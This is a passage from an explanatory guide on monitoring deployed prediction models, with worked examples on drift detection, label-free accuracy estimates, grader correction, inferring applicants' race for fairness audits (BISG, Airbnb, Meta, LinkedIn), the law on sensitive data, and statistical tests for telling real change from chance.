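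These tests raise false alarms because they detect changes in the inputs, while the lender cares about the model's accuracy. With 10,000 applicants in each batch, a rise in the share of students from 20% to 21.5% would be statistically significant at the 1% level, even if it had no effect on accuracy. A lender that tests 50 inputs every month will also get some alarms by chance, a problem covered in "Telling a real change from chance".

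Leest and colleagues report that drift in a model's inputs is only weakly correlated with loss of performance. Tests for input drift also miss changes in the link between inputs and outcomes, such as when a recession makes the same applicants riskier. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend testing separately for whether the data changed and whether performance fell by more than an agreed amount. The second test usually needs correct answers, so a drift alarm is most useful as a reason to collect some.

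### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A model's predicted probabilities can be used to estimate its accuracy before outcomes are known. If the lender's model uses the calibrated scores described earlier (50% for flagged applicants in group A and 10.5% for the others), it should be correct for 50% of the flagged applicants and 89.5% of the rest. With 24% of applicants flagged, its expected accuracy is 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 89.5%, or 80%. If the share flagged rises to 30% after the lender advertises to a new market, the estimate falls to 77.6%.

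*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two variants that depend less on the model's probabilities being accurate. One measures how far average confidence has fallen since the model's last test on cases with known answers, and subtracts that amount from the model's accuracy on that test. The other sets a confidence threshold so that the share of those old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on them. It then counts a new case as right only if the model's confidence is above the threshold.

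All of these methods assume that the relationship between confidence and correctness has stayed the same, but it changed in the improved economy described earlier. The model flagged 20.4% of applicants, so the method would estimate an accuracy of 81.4%, close to the true 82%. But it would still estimate precision at 50%, when precision had fallen to 35%. The accuracy estimate is close only because the model overestimates risk for everyone, which makes the method overestimate accuracy for flagged applicants and underestimate it for the rest, and these two errors nearly cancel out.

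The lender can check the 10.5% against repayment records, but it cannot check the 50% without making trial loans.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach asks whether other models that fit the old data equally well would give different answers to the new cases. Where they differ, the old data do not settle the answer, so the model in use is more likely to be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps:

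1. **Train.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. The average of these is the model's normal prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer takes many random batches of old cases that were not used in training. For each batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions and records the highest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the normal predictions. These values show how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.
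3. **Deploy.** D3M repeats the calculation on each batch of new cases. If the highest disagreement is above, say, 90% of the values from calibration, it raises an alarm.

The third step needs neither correct answers nor the training data, which helps a hospital that is not allowed to keep the developer's patient records.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets with shifts known to harm accuracy. The table gives the share of trials in which D3M detected the shift, with an allowed false alarm rate of 10%.

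| Data | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Everyday images, new collection | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tumour slides, different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

An older method, Detectron, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the training data and must retrain models during use. D3M's results on heart disease also varied widely between runs, so a hospital should not rely on a single small batch.

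They also tested D3M on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later half-year batches. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few false alarms, fewer than the drift tests they compared it with. When they trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added other age groups, performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change.

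D3M assumes that the link between inputs and correct answers has not changed. If the lender starts advertising to students, the alternative models may disagree about applicants with short credit histories, and D3M can raise an alarm. But if a recession makes the same applicants riskier, the models will agree as much as before, and D3M will not raise an alarm. D3M can also fail when the original model is poor. If the alternatives already disagree with it as much on old cases as on new ones, a harmful shift triggers the alarm only about as often as chance would.

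Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that a large enough rise in disagreement means lower accuracy, but its condition is impossible to meet. Disagreement would have to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new data, defined as the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement is one such event, so its probability cannot rise by more than that distance. The experiments are therefore the only support for treating disagreement as a sign of lower accuracy.

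### Replaying a shift on old cases

If the lender knows what has changed, it can make the same change to old cases whose outcomes it knows and test how well the model performs on them. In October 2026, Leest and colleagues published a method for this that separates changes in who the people are from data faults that cause the organisation to record the same people differently.

The two kinds need opposite treatment. Leest and colleagues used a model that predicts which customers of a music service will leave. In one scenario, more customers really had become inactive. In another, a fault recorded half of all customers as inactive. They used two existing methods to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate on a scale from 0 to 1. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport matches current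 customers to similar old ones and uses their outcomes.

| What changed | Error if assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works for one kind of change and does harm when used for the other. When both kinds happened at once, assuming that nothing had changed worked better than using either method.

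In the new method, an analyst first reproduces the data fault on the old cases, for example by deleting the age of 60% of customers and filling the gaps as the live system does. The analyst then weights the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the fault did not affect. The model scores the altered cases, and the analyst compares its predictions with the known outcomes. Running the test again without the fault shows how much repairing it would improve the predictions.

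In the experiment most relevant to a lender, the researchers added faults to data on LendingClub loans issued from 2007 to 2018. When they made values go missing, accuracy estimates that assumed no change were off by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Importance weighting reduced this error to 1.8 points, and the new method reduced it to 1.5. When they altered how inputs were calculated, the errors were 8.6, 2.8 and 1.4 points respectively. For the F1 score with missing values, however, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than the new method.

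This approach would have suited the Equifax fault of 2022. Once a lender knew that Equifax had calculated some facts from a fixed date, it could have recalculated them in the same wrong way for past borrowers and counted how many decisions changed.

The method depends on someone identifying the fault, which the researchers mostly assumed had happened. It also cannot reproduce a change that does not show up in the inputs. In a 12-week demonstration on the music service, where outcomes took 37 days to arrive, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. None of the reproduced changes accounted for the increase.

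### Correcting an automatic grader

Without new correct answers, no method can reliably detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. But even a few correct answers can be very useful when an organisation combines them with many cheap, imperfect answers.

Suppose a bank's chatbot produces 10,000 replies in a month and an automatic grader marks 6% of them wrong. The grader may be a model judge, a language model used to grade another system's outputs, whose reliability is a subject for "Monitoring systems that generate text". The bank picks 400 of the replies at random and has people review them. People find 9% wrong, while the grader marks 5% of the same replies wrong. The grader's figure is therefore four points too low on this sample, and the bank adds the difference to the overall figure:

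corrected error rate = 6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%

The corrected error rate is higher than the 9% that people found in the sample because the sample was slightly easier than the full set. The grader marked 5% of the sample wrong, compared with 6% of the full set, and the correction adjusts for that difference.

The uncertainty depends on how often people and the grader object to the same replies, which the percentages alone do not reveal. Assume they agree on 16 wrong replies:

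| | People: wrong | People: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Grader: right | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

They disagree about 24 replies, or 6%. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to random sampling, is

√[(0.06 − 0.04²) ÷ 400] = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

Here 0.04 is the average difference between people's judgments and the grader's. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 7.6% to 12.4%.

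This calculation assumes that the 400 replies are a simple random sample, that the reviewers are right, and that the grader works the same way on all 10,000. It also treats the 6% as exact, which is correct if the bank wants the error rate for that month's replies. The interval would be only slightly wider for an estimate of future replies of the same kind.

The correction does not require a good grader, but using a poor one can give a wider interval than using none. If the human reviewers agreed with the grader on all 20 replies it marked wrong, the margin would shrink from 2.4 points to 1.9. If they agreed on fewer than 12, the bank would get a narrower interval from the 400 human reviews alone, which have a margin of 2.8 points.

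A single correction for all customers can also be wrong for a particular group, because the grader might be harsher on, for example, replies to customers who write in a second language. To measure a fairness gap, the bank needs a separate correction for each group. If only 80 of the 400 reviews came from one group, and the pattern of disagreement were the same, the margin of error for that group would be about 5.3 points.

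### Repeating the correction over time

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to build a continuous monitor. At each step, the monitor uses a few cases with known correct answers and many more with a grader's answers to update its estimate of the average error since monitoring began. It then calculates a lower limit for that average and raises an alarm if the limit exceeds the highest plausible error at launch plus a chosen tolerance. The limit remains valid however often somebody checks it. The monitor also adjusts how much it relies on the grader according to how well the grader's answers have matched the correct ones so far.

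In the experiments, each step had one case with a correct answer and 15 without. The experiments compared the monitor with one that used only the correct answers and, for images, with one that used no correct answers.

| Test | True error passed the limit | Alarm with both kinds of answer | Alarm with correct answers only | Alarm with no correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with growing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 | None in the period |
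| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 | Not reported here |

For the language model, the grader saved about 30 human answers out of 530, a modest saving that required grading some 7,500 others by machine. Better graders saved more. The average time to an alarm was about 450 steps with the strongest, GPT-4.1, and 509 with the weakest. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, and a bank that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer for an alarm. The method averages over every step since the start, so a system that has worked well for years could get much worse before the alarm went off. A bank could restart the average at regular intervals, but each restart would bring a new chance of a false alarm.

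The guarantee holds regardless of the grader's quality, but the cases with correct answers must come from the same population as the rest. A lender's repayment records don't meet this condition because they exclude applicants it refused. The lender can meet the condition by approving a random tenth of flagged applicants and giving each of them ten times the weight. The results would still be about a year old, like the lender's other repayment figures.

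## Finding out which groups people belong to

Every fairness check in the lender's monitoring plan compares groups, so the lender has to know who belongs to which, and often it doesn't. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that US credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, but may not ask applicants their race except in a voluntary question used only to check compliance. Mortgage lenders do have to collect this information. Elsewhere, organisations never thought to ask, or people prefer not to answer. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have given their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026).

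### Asking people and linking records

Self-reports are the best evidence of how people see themselves, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a lender approves 80% of loan applicants in one group and 60% in another, then surveys them all after its decisions. If 10% of approved applicants reply but only 5% of refused ones do, the approval rates among those who reply are 89% and 75%. The gap looks like 14 points instead of 20, even though approved applicants replied at the same rate in both groups, and so did refused ones. Asking before the decision avoids this particular error. LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct for it statistically. Their estimates had the right direction but an unreliable size, and they would have had to redo the correction for every system they tested.

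An organisation can also link its customers to records that already state which group they belong to, such as a hospital's registration forms. These links tend to fail more often for some groups than for others. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's advertising system by uploading lists from North Carolina's voter records with equal numbers of Black and white people. With Meta's balancing system on, about 42% of the ad views went to Black users and 58% to white users. This imbalance could have arisen because a larger share of the white voters were matched to Meta accounts.

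### Inferring race from a name and address

The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six racial or ethnic categories. With only two categories, it works like this:

1. **Surname.** The analyst looks up the applicant's surname in a census table. Suppose 70% of people with that name are white and 30% are Black.
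2. **Location.** Another census table gives the share of each group's national population that lives in the applicant's postal area, say 0.01% of white people and 0.04% of Black people.
3. **Multiplication.** The products are 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012.
4. **Scaling.** Dividing each product by their sum, 0.019, gives a 37% probability that the applicant is white and a 63% probability that the applicant is Black.

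The calculation assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. It also works only for the country whose census supplied the tables. When LinkedIn's researchers compared BISG with members' own answers, adding first names did not meaningfully improve the estimates, and leaving out location made them worse for smaller groups.

US regulators used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics objected that the method seemed to exaggerate racial gaps. This is surprising, because assigning people to the wrong groups should make the gaps look smaller.

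### How wrong labels change a gap

Return to the two equal groups with approval rates of 80% and 60%, and suppose a proxy puts a random 20% of each group in the other one. The measured approval rates are

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% and 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%

The gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20. When the groups are the same size, random errors multiply the gap by 1 minus twice the error rate, here 0.6, so an analyst who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing 12 by 0.6. An analyst who doesn't know it will react late, because the lender's alarm goes off when the measured gap in flags widens by five points, and with this proxy the true gap would have to widen by more than eight points to trigger it.

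The error is much larger when one group is small. If the groups had 900 and 100 members, the same proxy would label 260 people as belonging to the smaller group, but 180 of them would belong to the larger one. The 20-point gap would be measured as 5.6 points.

Chen and colleagues explain how the opposite can happen. They imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. A lender approves everybody in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. A proxy that assigns people to the more common group in their neighbourhood produces rates of 100% and 0%. It misclassifies 30% of each group, and these errors aren't random, because the disadvantaged people it misclassifies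 are exactly those the lender approved.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in every group instead. Somebody in the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an advantaged applicant and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. The table compares the two methods for this lender, another of Chen and colleagues' examples and a third, invented case. A positive gap means the advantaged group gets more approvals.

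| How the lender decides | True gap | Assigning the likelier group | Weighting by probability | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everybody in the richer area and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of advantaged and 80% of disadvantaged people in the richer area, 20% and 30% in the poorer one | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| Approves 80% of advantaged and 60% of disadvantaged people in both areas | 20 | 8 | 3 | −52 to 60 |

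Weighting looks like the better method until the last row, where the lender treats neighbours differently because of their group and weighting hides nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues prove that the error has a single source:

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance between group membership and approval within a neighbourhood) ÷ (group's share of applicants)

In the last row, the covariance for the advantaged group is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042 in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.084, so the method underestimates that group's approval rate by 8.4 percentage points and overestimates the other group's by the same amount. Weighting is accurate if people with the same name and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group, but that is a poor assumption when looking for discrimination.

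They also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which recorded applicants' answers about race. When location was the only proxy, assigning people to a group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign someone to a group from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

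### Reporting a range

Later researchers have calculated every gap consistent with the data, as in the last column of the table. In the second case, 73 of the 100 people in the richer neighbourhood get loans. At most 30 of those 73 can be disadvantaged, so at least 43 must be advantaged. Applying the same reasoning to both neighbourhoods gives the range from −14 to 94 points. This range correctly reflects the data but is too wide to be useful for an alarm. It narrows as the proxies become better at predicting either a person's group or the lender's decision.

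Narrower answers require assumptions. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes BIRDiE, a method that assumes surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share a race, a location and other recorded facts. Under this assumption, if approvals in one neighbourhood differ by surname, race must account for the difference. The assumption would fail if a loan officer reacted to the name itself. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) instead estimates what share of a set of people, such as everyone approved, belongs to a group, without trying to label individuals correctly.

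The lender's best option is probably to combine the proxy with applicants' own answers. If a random sample of applicants volunteer their race before the decision, the lender can compare the proxy with their answers, separately for approved and refused applicants, and correct the overall figures. Human reviews can be used to correct an automatic grader in a similar way, and both methods fail if the sample is not random.

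### Airbnb and perceived race

Airbnb infers race from photographs. Its Project Lighthouse, started in 2020, measures the share of US guests whose reservation goes through after they click "Reserve" (the booking success rate). According to Fortune (2022), the company used first names and profile photos to judge the race of guests in a random sample of 750,000 requests from 2021.

| Perceived race | Booking success rate |
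|---|---|
| White | 94.1% |
| Asian | 93.4% |
| Latino | 93.4% |
| Black | 91.4% |

The lowest success rate is 97% of the highest, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule. But the failure rates are 8.6% for Black guests and 5.9% for white guests, so a Black guest was nearly one and a half times as likely to be left without a booking.

Labels from photographs are suited to detecting discrimination by Airbnb hosts, because a host who discriminates can react only to how a guest appears. They would be a bad way to record how people identify. Airbnb keeps the labels apart from its ordinary records, and an outside party estimates perceived race, as Osoba and colleagues describe. Airbnb also groups similar records so that none stands out, and it says in its *2024 update* that it does not associate the results with specific people or accounts. Guests still have to trust both organisations, and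 nobody asks them before labelling their photographs.

Airbnb later reported that success rates had improved, and it attributed the improvement partly to changes it had made to the product. The effect of those changes is hard to check without a comparison group.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta measured group membership under a court's supervision. In June 2022, the US government alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta settled without admitting liability. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta had to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and build a new delivery system, the Variance Reduction System.

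Meta takes users' sex from their own reports and estimates their race with BISG. Among users who fit an advertiser's targeting, Meta's system compares each group's share of all ad views in the past 30 days with its share of views of the housing ad. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each account for half of all views but for 40% and 60% of the housing ad's views, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers bids on the advertiser's behalf to bring the shares closer together.

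The settlement required a minimum share of housing ads to stay within each limit:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The reviewer, Guidehouse, confirmed that Meta narrowly met its targets on race for September to December 2023. Among ads with at least 300 views, 81.3% were within the 10% limit on variance and 58.8% were within the 5% limit. Guidehouse recalculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied and had no access to the company's internal data. The limits also apply to race as estimated by BISG, not to people's actual race. If BISG assigned a random 20% of each of two groups to the other group, a measured variance of 10% would correspond to a true variance of almost 17%.

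Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same ad with and without it, 36 times in all. In all 18 tests on race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The comparison is partly circular, because they estimated Meta's baseline from the average audience of the ads the system had adjusted. It still shows that the system changes who sees an ad.

With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using a hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) likewise warns that Meta can meet the targets by "leveling down". The targets are also based on views rather than people, so 100 views by one woman balance one view each by 100 men. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit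 ads, but this seemed to have little effect. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they labelled it as a housing ad.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Its case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports, the last covering May to August 2024. The page therefore does not show whether Meta was still meeting the targets in the final 22 months of the planned period.

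### The privacy objection

Osoba and colleagues set out the case against collecting such data at all. Someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results, or the company could later use a fairness dataset to discriminate. Both harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect. Their reply is that without measurement, unfair treatment goes unnoticed. They therefore built a system in which LinkedIn measures gaps without any team seeing a member's identity, estimated race and results together:

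1. The testing team calculates BISG probabilities and adds members' self-reports, after randomly changing about 5% of these so that no single record is certain to be true.
2. The testing team and the product team each encrypt the member IDs with their own key, then encrypt each other's. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so they can match rows without reading the IDs, which they then delete.
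3. The testing team multiplies the product team's encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds them up, without decrypting them.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group.

The random changes offer weak protection by themselves. A given answer can be up to 90 times as likely for people in one true category as for people in another, and the researchers rely on the encryption and deletion for most of the protection.

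LinkedIn has used the system on two ranking models and found no statistically significant disadvantage for any group. Because the method weights people by probability, it could miss unequal treatment of members with similar names and addresses. The second test also left out residents of some states because of local privacy laws. Every group's ranking quality in that test was below 80% of the figure for all users, which suggests the people tested were not typical.

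Encryption addresses concerns about leaks better than concerns about consent. Some people will object to a company guessing their race even if no employee ever sees the guess. A company could partly address this objection by telling people about the measurement and letting them opt out, but that would leave another gap in the data.

### The law on using sensitive data

EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health and some other matters, but not to data on sex or age. A European lender can therefore compare men with women much more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They had to restrict access to the data, avoid sharing it with other organisations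 and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

The new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, extends the permission to deployers. Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that it remains an exception, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the test as strict necessity. The National Law Review reports that European data protection authorities had asked for that test in January 2026, along with a narrow scope and robust safeguards. The digital rights network EDRi still complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards. Deleting data after a correction suits a one-off check better than ongoing monitoring. For ongoing monitoring, a lender could collect a new sample for each check and delete it afterwards.

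In the United States, the restriction on asking about race remains, but one reason for estimating it is now weaker. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule it had proposed the previous November. Since 21 July, its credit regulation has excluded disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Neither change forbids lenders from testing their own models. Under a separate rule that KPMG describes, small-business lenders must start collecting data on applicants by 1 January 2028.

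### Combinations of attributes

Even perfect data on race and sex can hide a problem if the lender examines them one at a time. Suppose it has 100 applicants in each of four groups:

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Group B | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A system can show no gap by sex and none by group, yet leave women in group A and men in group B 20 points behind the others. Checks on such combinations are called intersectional. Two sexes, six racial categories and three age bands make 36 groups, many of them too small for a reliable result. Combining proxies also increases error. If one proxy is right about race 80% of the time and another is right about sex 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both are right for only 76% of people.

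LinkedIn merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group for one of its tests. The test compared people in neighbouring positions in a ranking, so using six categories would have required enough examples of each of the 15 pairings. Merging the groups made the test more sensitive to a disadvantage that all three shared, but averaging them together could have hidden a disadvantage that affected only Native American members.

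A lender can also search for badly served groups that nobody has named. It trains a second, simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict the first model's errors from facts already on the application. Loan officers overrule 25% of the flags in group A, for instance, but a tree might show that they overrule 12 of 20 flags on seasonal workers who rent their homes. A search through hundreds of combinations will always turn up some pattern, so the lender should search half the data and check the finding on the other half. If officers overruled only 6 of 22 such flags in the second half, the pattern was probably a fluke.

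The search needs no protected attributes, so it suits a lender that has none. However, it can find only groups that can be described using data from the application form, and someone still has to find out who the seasonal workers are. If most of them come from one country, the way the model treats irregular income may also discriminate by national origin.

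## Telling a real change from chance

Measured accuracy and fairness gaps change from month to month even when a system has not, because each month brings different people. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) estimated how much of this movement a stable model would show. Xu applied a model that predicts which US mortgage borrowers will repay early to 20,000 loans a month and tracked the area under the ROC curve. Xu then simulated the same months with a fixed link between scores and early repayment, keeping the real loans and the real number of early repayments. The simulations reproduced 78% (57–100%) of the variance between months for 2004 to 2015 and 70% (48–100%) for 2016 to 2025, though the wide ranges make both figures uncertain. Anyone who investigated every dip in the monthly results would probably have spent most of their time on chance and changes in the mix of loans.

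### How many cases a comparison needs

Take a hospital whose sepsis model catches about 80% of real cases. Last year it treated 50 sepsis patients from one group and 500 from another. The standard error of the gap in true positive rates is

√[(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) + (0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500)] = 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 12 points. If the hospital measures a gap of 5 points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 17 points in the same direction to 7 points in the other. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so the margin would be 11 points even with unlimited cases in the larger one.

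The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose the true rates are 75% and 80%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. With equal groups, the formula that Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give becomes

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² = about 1,090

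The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Only patients who actually have sepsis count as cases, so if 4% of visits involve sepsis, as at the University of Michigan, 1,090 cases require about 27,000 visits per group. If the hospital tolerates a gap of 2 points and wants to show that the true gap is larger, the 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.03 and the requirement rises to about 3,030 cases.

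The number of people needed to detect a gap also depends on the measure. Singh and colleagues examined a model that predicts income from US census data, with a true positive rate of 79% for white people and 68% for Black people. Detecting that 11-point gap takes 1,379 people. Detecting a 9-point gap in selection rates takes 855, and a 6-point gap in precision takes 4,364. These figures assume that the auditor can sample each group in proportion to how much the measure varies within it. A lender can do this by choosing which applicants' files to review, even though it cannot choose who applies.

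The lender's plan is to raise an alarm when the gap in flag rates is five points wider than at launch. With 1,000 applicants a month from each group, the gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a false alarm would occur about once in 600 months. With 100 applicants a month from each group, the standard deviation is 5.4 points, and false alarms would occur about twice a year.

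### Many measures, many months

Suppose the lender tracks five measures for four groups and tests each of them every month. That makes 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 tests a year. At the 5% level, each test has a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so the lender should expect 12 a year. These will tend to cluster because the measures describe the same applicants, but the average stays at 12.

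The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each test must then reach 0.02%, and the chance of even one false alarm in the year is at most 5%. The correction also makes real changes easier to miss. With 1,090 cases per group, the hospital's chance of detecting its five-point gap falls from 80% to 18%, and it would need about 2,880 cases per group to get back to 80%.

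A gentler method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It uses p-values, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. The analyst sorts the month's 20 p-values and compares each with a limit, which is its rank times 0.05 ÷ 20. Suppose the four smallest are these, and the other 16 are all above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
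|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |

The third row is the lowest that meets its limit, so the lender investigates the top three results. The Bonferroni correction, applied to the same 20 tests, would have kept only the top one. If nothing has changed anywhere, about one month in 20 still produces a false alarm. Dolin and colleagues point to related procedures, such as SAFFRON, for streams of tests with no planned end.

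The easiest remedy is to run fewer tests. If the lender names one main measure in advance and tests it quarterly for four groups, it runs 16 tests a year and should expect 0.8 false alarms, even without correcting for multiple tests. It can still use the other measures to find possible problems to investigate.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Control charts come from factory quality control. The simplest kind plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when a point falls more than three standard deviations from its normal level. The lender's triggers for the flag rate in group A, 20% and 28%, already work in roughly this way. With 1,000 applicants a month, that rate has a standard deviation of 1.35 percentage points, so the triggers are about three standard deviations below and above the 24% at launch.

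Such a chart judges each month separately, so it is slow to notice a small change that lasts. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) carries the evidence forward:

new sum = old sum + this month's gap − normal gap − allowance

If the result is negative, the analyst resets it to zero. An alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual settings as an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of four. For the lender's gap in flag rates, that means 0.85 and 6.8 points. The normal gap is 12 points, and the monthly figures here are invented:

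| Month | Gap | Change in the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 14.5 | +1.65 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 13.5 | +0.65 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 15.0 | +2.15 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 14.5 | +1.65 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 14.0 | +1.15 | 7.40 (alarm) |

No single month came near the plan's trigger of 17 points, yet the chart detected the change in half a year. The allowance determines which changes the chart detects fastest. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, the best allowance is half the shift the analyst wants to detect. A small allowance works well for small shifts but makes the chart slow to detect large ones.

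The threshold is harder to get right. In *KAISEN* (2026), Roy, Girmachew and Chavan tested a cumulative sum monitor on simulated patients for 16 invented disease-prediction tasks. At one threshold, the monitor raised 27 false alarms and missed eight shifts, and seven of those missed shifts were in simulated populations that had no false alarms. The threshold was too low for some populations and too high for others, so a hospital that copies another hospital's threshold may get false alarms or miss real shifts. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) took the normal level and the standard deviation from batches of training data. Models usually do better on the data they learned from, so a chart set up this way could raise alarms about a model that is working as well as can be expected in practice. A few months of the deployer's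 own results make a safer baseline.

### Testing by betting

An ordinary significance test is valid when the analyst fixes the sample size beforehand and tests the data once. Monitoring teams instead test whenever new data arrive and stop when they see something alarming. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that someone who keeps recalculating a p-value this way is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

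Sequential tests remain valid under this kind of checking. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build one from an imaginary bettor who doubts that a system is fair. She starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new pair of people, one from each group. After each pair, her capital changes by this rule:

new capital = old capital × [1 + stake × (result in group A − result in group B)]

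She may choose any stake between −1 and 1, but must choose it before she sees the pair. If her capital ever reaches 20, she stops and declares the system unfair.

The lender can use this to check its loan officers. Earlier, they overruled 25% of the model's flags in group A and 10% in another group; suppose the other group is B. The bettor takes the next flagged applicant from each group, counts an overruled flag as 1 and any other as 0, and always stakes 0.5. The first six pairs might go like this:

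| Pair | Overruled in A? | Overruled in B? | Multiply by | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | No | No | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.69 |

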